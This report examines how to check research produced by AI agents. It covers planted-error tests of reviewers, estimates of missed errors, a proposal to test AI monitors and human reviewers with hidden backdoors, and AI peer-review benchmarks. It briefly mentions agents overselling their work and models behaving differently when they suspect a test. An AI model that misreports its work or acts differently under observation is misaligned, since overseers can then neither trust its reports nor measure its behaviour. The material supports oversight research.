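
Collecting scores is not enough, as US airport screening shows. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that airports had sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) incomplete data on planted images in every year from 2009 to 2014, and that the TSA had not analyzed the data nationally. The TSA had also found that the pass rates from one of its own covert testing programs were probably too high. In 2017 the TSA concluded that planted images help keep screeners vigilant but are of little use for designing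 their training.

Planting targets can also change how people search, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. In the paper's own experiment, volunteers looked for simulated tumors, which appeared in 4% of images. In one condition, two people read every image. In the other, one person read each image, and extra images with planted targets raised the share with a target to 44%. People in the second condition were readier to report a target, and they reported more real ones and more false ones. There was no convincing evidence that they were better at telling images with a target from images without one. Two earlier studies cited in the paper, of cervical cancer screening and baggage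 screening, did find that people got better at this after bursts of frequent targets.

Errors in agents' research are not yet rare enough to be a problem for reviewers, since most of the papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark failed the integrity check. They could become that rare as agents improve. Planted errors might then keep reviewers alert, but would probably also make them reject more sound work.

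### Estimating the errors a reviewer missed

Suppose a reviewer of agents' reports catches 14 of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. The same reviewer has also found 35 real errors. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, those 35 are about 70% of all the real errors:

estimated total = 35 / 0.70 = 50

The reviewer has therefore missed about 15 errors. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by releasing marked fish and seeing what share of them are in the next catch.

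The estimate is rough. The ends of the interval give totals of about 40 and 77 errors, so the reviewer may have missed as few as five or as many as 42. If the reviewer had caught 140 of 200 planted errors, the range for missed errors would be about 11 to 20.

Twenty planted errors are also too few to show which of two reviewers is better. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula accurately predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

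*r*₂ = *kr*₁ / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁]

Here *r*₁ is the reliability of the original test and *k* is the new test's length divided by the original's. With the airport's figures, cutting the test from 100 images to 20 (*k* = 0.2) would reduce its reliability from 0.7 to about 0.32. Research reviewers may differ from one another more than trained screeners do, in which case a shorter test would be enough.

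The assumption that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones is a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose the reviewer caught 13 of 15 planted wrong numbers but only one of five planted missing experiments, and that the 35 real errors the reviewer found were 30 wrong numbers and five missing experiments. Calculating each kind separately gives 30/(13/15) + 5/(1/5), or about 60 real errors in total, so the reviewer has missed about 25 instead of 15. Most of those 25 are missing experiments, and the estimate for that kind depends on a single planted error being caught.

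This correction only works for kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make some errors that no human researcher would, and training on human approval may leave mainly errors that reviewers tend to miss. In either case, planted errors would be easier to catch than real ones, and the estimate of missed errors would be too low. Planted errors can also be too hard to catch. The team that tested reviewers of DiscoveryAgent's paper removed the obvious planted errors before the test, which would make the estimate too high.

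A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer who rejected every report would catch every planted error, so the test needs sound reports too. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that 100 flawed and 100 clean cases would measure a reviewer's *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. For tests of people who review AI-produced research, they suggest taking verified analyses and planting flaws such as a sign error, an unsuitable statistical test, or test data that leaked into the training data. As at the airport, reviewers should learn afterwards which flaws were planted and receive the clean version, so that no planted flaw ends up in a published result.

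### A proposal for AI companies to disclose their miss rates

In November 2026, the AI safety organization Apollo Research proposed that AI companies test their own oversight with planted flaws and disclose the results. The proposal appears in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, where Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) examine how companies are delegating their research and its review to AI agents. They estimate that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50.

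Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant flaws throughout their agents' activity, such as code changes containing a hidden backdoor, and report the share missed by both the AI monitors and the human reviewers who come after them. Apollo has already run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. As precedents, they cite airport screening and the rule that US clinical laboratories must analyze samples whose correct results they don't know.

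Companies would have to disclose separate figures for monitors and reviewers, along with the overall share of planted flaws that escape both. Suppose the monitors at one company miss 5% of planted flaws and its reviewers catch none of those. At another company, the monitors miss 50% and the reviewers catch 90% of those. Both companies would report that 5% escaped, but only the second has reviewers who can compensate for a failing monitor.

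Pistillo and colleagues propose a second test that is closer to reviewing research narratives. A company would plant flawed proposals from agents in major decisions it reserves for people, such as whether to release a model, and report how many of those proposals people overrule. They warn that such tests probably overstate how well oversight works, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. They also want outsiders to examine what companies report, which seems wise given the TSA's inflated pass rates.

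### How better automated checks can weaken human ones

Gan and Gan's paper, from September 2026, asks what happens to people's ability to check work when a machine does most of the checking. They use the bell-curve model and assume that independent sources of evidence add up as the square of *d′*:

*d′*² = baseline + human skill + automated checker

Gan and Gan set the baseline for detection by people without special training at 0.25 and hold the false alarm rate at 5%.

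Suppose human skill is 0.48. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, people and checker together catch about 53% of errors, and one more unit of human skill would raise this to 64%. With a strong checker that contributes 16, they catch 99.3%, and one more unit of skill would add only 0.2 percentage points, so an organization with the strong checker would gain very little by paying people to practice.

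Gan and Gan simulated organizations that choose how much practice and training to pay for, knowing that the checker will sometimes be unavailable.

| | Human skill kept | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when the checker first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checker | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Strong checker | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% |

In the model, the organization with the strong checker bears the full cost of every error, and the checker lowers its expected costs overall, so the organization isn't being careless. Retraining begins as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods the gap between the two organizations shrinks to six points. But retraining can't help with decisions people make before it takes effect. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and training takes four periods to have any effect, they need to start with 37% more skill than the job requires.

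These figures come from a simulation, and evidence from real workplaces is limited. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. After several clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain the drop.

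The model covers a checker that people know has failed. A research team may face a worse case: a checker that appears to work but misses a new kind of error. Gan and Gan suggest testing the checker regularly on new cases to detect this. They also suggest rules like those for US nuclear reactor operators, who must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter and pass a test every year. Under similar rules, a research reviewer would have to check some reports without AI and take regular tests with planted errors.

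### Rerunning, retesting and replicating

Some checks don't depend on how carefully anyone reads the agent's report. The simplest is to run the agent's code again and compare the output with the reported numbers. This should expose any result the code never produced, but it will reproduce any mistake in the code and any result the agent typed into it by hand. Rerunning the quantum kernel agent's launcher would again give 41 complete outputs and none of the four missing experiments. A rerun may also need the original random seeds, which the makers of many systems don't release.

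A successful rerun can even make a reviewer too confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code either was correct, had a defect that made the automated checks fail, or had a silent defect that passed those checks. People readily noticed the defects that caused a visible failure. They often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that could not reveal the defect. A useful check would come out differently if the suspected flaw were present. For example, a reviewer who suspects a calculation can give the program an input with a known answer.

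A *held-out test* measures the result on data the agent has never seen. It is good at exposing lucky selection. In the earlier example of 20 equally good models, the best one scored about 81.9% by chance but would probably score about 80% on fresh data. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues hid from their automated researchers served this purpose. A held-out test gradually loses its value if the agent learns its score and tries again, because the agent can then select for luck on the new data too. It also requires a score, and it can't show whether the score measures the right thing or whether the agent's conclusion follows from its results.

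The most thorough check is replication by a separate team that starts from the research question, writes its own code and runs its own experiments. Such a team is unlikely to repeat an accidental mistake in the original program. It should not read the agent's report beforehand, because it might then adopt the same questionable assumptions. A second group of agents built on the same model may share those assumptions even without reading the report. If the two teams disagree, someone still has to find out which is wrong.

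Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws each of these three checks would find in the same set of agent-run projects.

### AI reviewers and 100 planted errors

AI reviewers can read every report, which people can't. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. Some errors altered statements, and others deleted important information. The models caught nearly all the errors in a first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler.

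The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found a similar pattern with papers from eight subject areas. Their best system caught 71.6% of planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%.

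These systems caught far more errors than the human reviewers who missed most of those inserted into medical papers. However, the results aren't directly comparable because the papers and errors were different.

All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a plan before the study) and about having reported all measures. A careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had left anything out, but none of the systems did.

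The seven misses also show the limits of adding more reviewers. If the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking had made mistakes independently, all of them would miss a given error about once in 6,500 times. All 11 actually missed the same seven errors out of 100. An organization that combined many AI reviewers and assumed their mistakes were independent would badly underestimate how many omissions get through. Comparing an agent's results with its original plan should expose some of these omissions.

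Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and many that didn't match a planted error may have been wrong or may have found real flaws in the original papers. An AI model judged which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. The tests used models available between March and June 2026, so newer ones may do better.

A persuasive write-up can also sway an AI reviewer, as Greenblatt found with agents that oversold their work. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes this as a more general weakness of AI tools for peer review. Organizations should test AI reviewers with planted errors too, and put some of those errors in especially well-written reports.

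### Cost and coverage

| Check | Work it can cover | Main cost | Flaws it may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning code | Any run with complete code and data | Computing time | Mistakes in the code or design |
| Held-out test | Results with a clear score | Collecting and protecting new data | A poor measure or an unsupported conclusion |
| Separate replication | A few important results | Often about as much as the original study | Assumptions that both teams share |
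| AI reviewers | Every report | Sorting true findings from false alarms | Omissions and errors that all models miss |

(Planted errors are not in the table because they measure the reviewers, human or AI, and don't find real flaws.)

Running an AI reviewer can cost very little, but checking its comments can take a person hours. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper, or four cents for each planted error it caught. The commercial tool Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper and nearly $9 per error, although it found errors that the other systems missed. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, which would take a person more than four hours to check at five minutes each.

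Sending only the doubtful cases to people saves time, but how much depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach a reliability of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 1,000 tasks, that is a difference of 96 reviews, which a company would not have anticipated by comparing only the systems' accuracy.

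A research team could rerun the code and use AI reviewers for every result, use held-out tests wherever a result has a score, and reserve replication for results that would change an important decision. It should also replicate a few accepted results chosen at random to learn what the other checks miss. Even if 20 randomly chosen results all replicate, the share of accepted results that would fail could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14).

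Failed replications could also show whether planted errors are realistic, like the covert tests at the airport. Once someone has confirmed that the original result was wrong, the team has a real error that its reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors but, judging by replications, only 40% of real ones, the planted errors are too easy to catch. At a 40% catch rate, the 35 real errors that the reviewer found in the earlier example would imply a total of about 88, with 53 missed.
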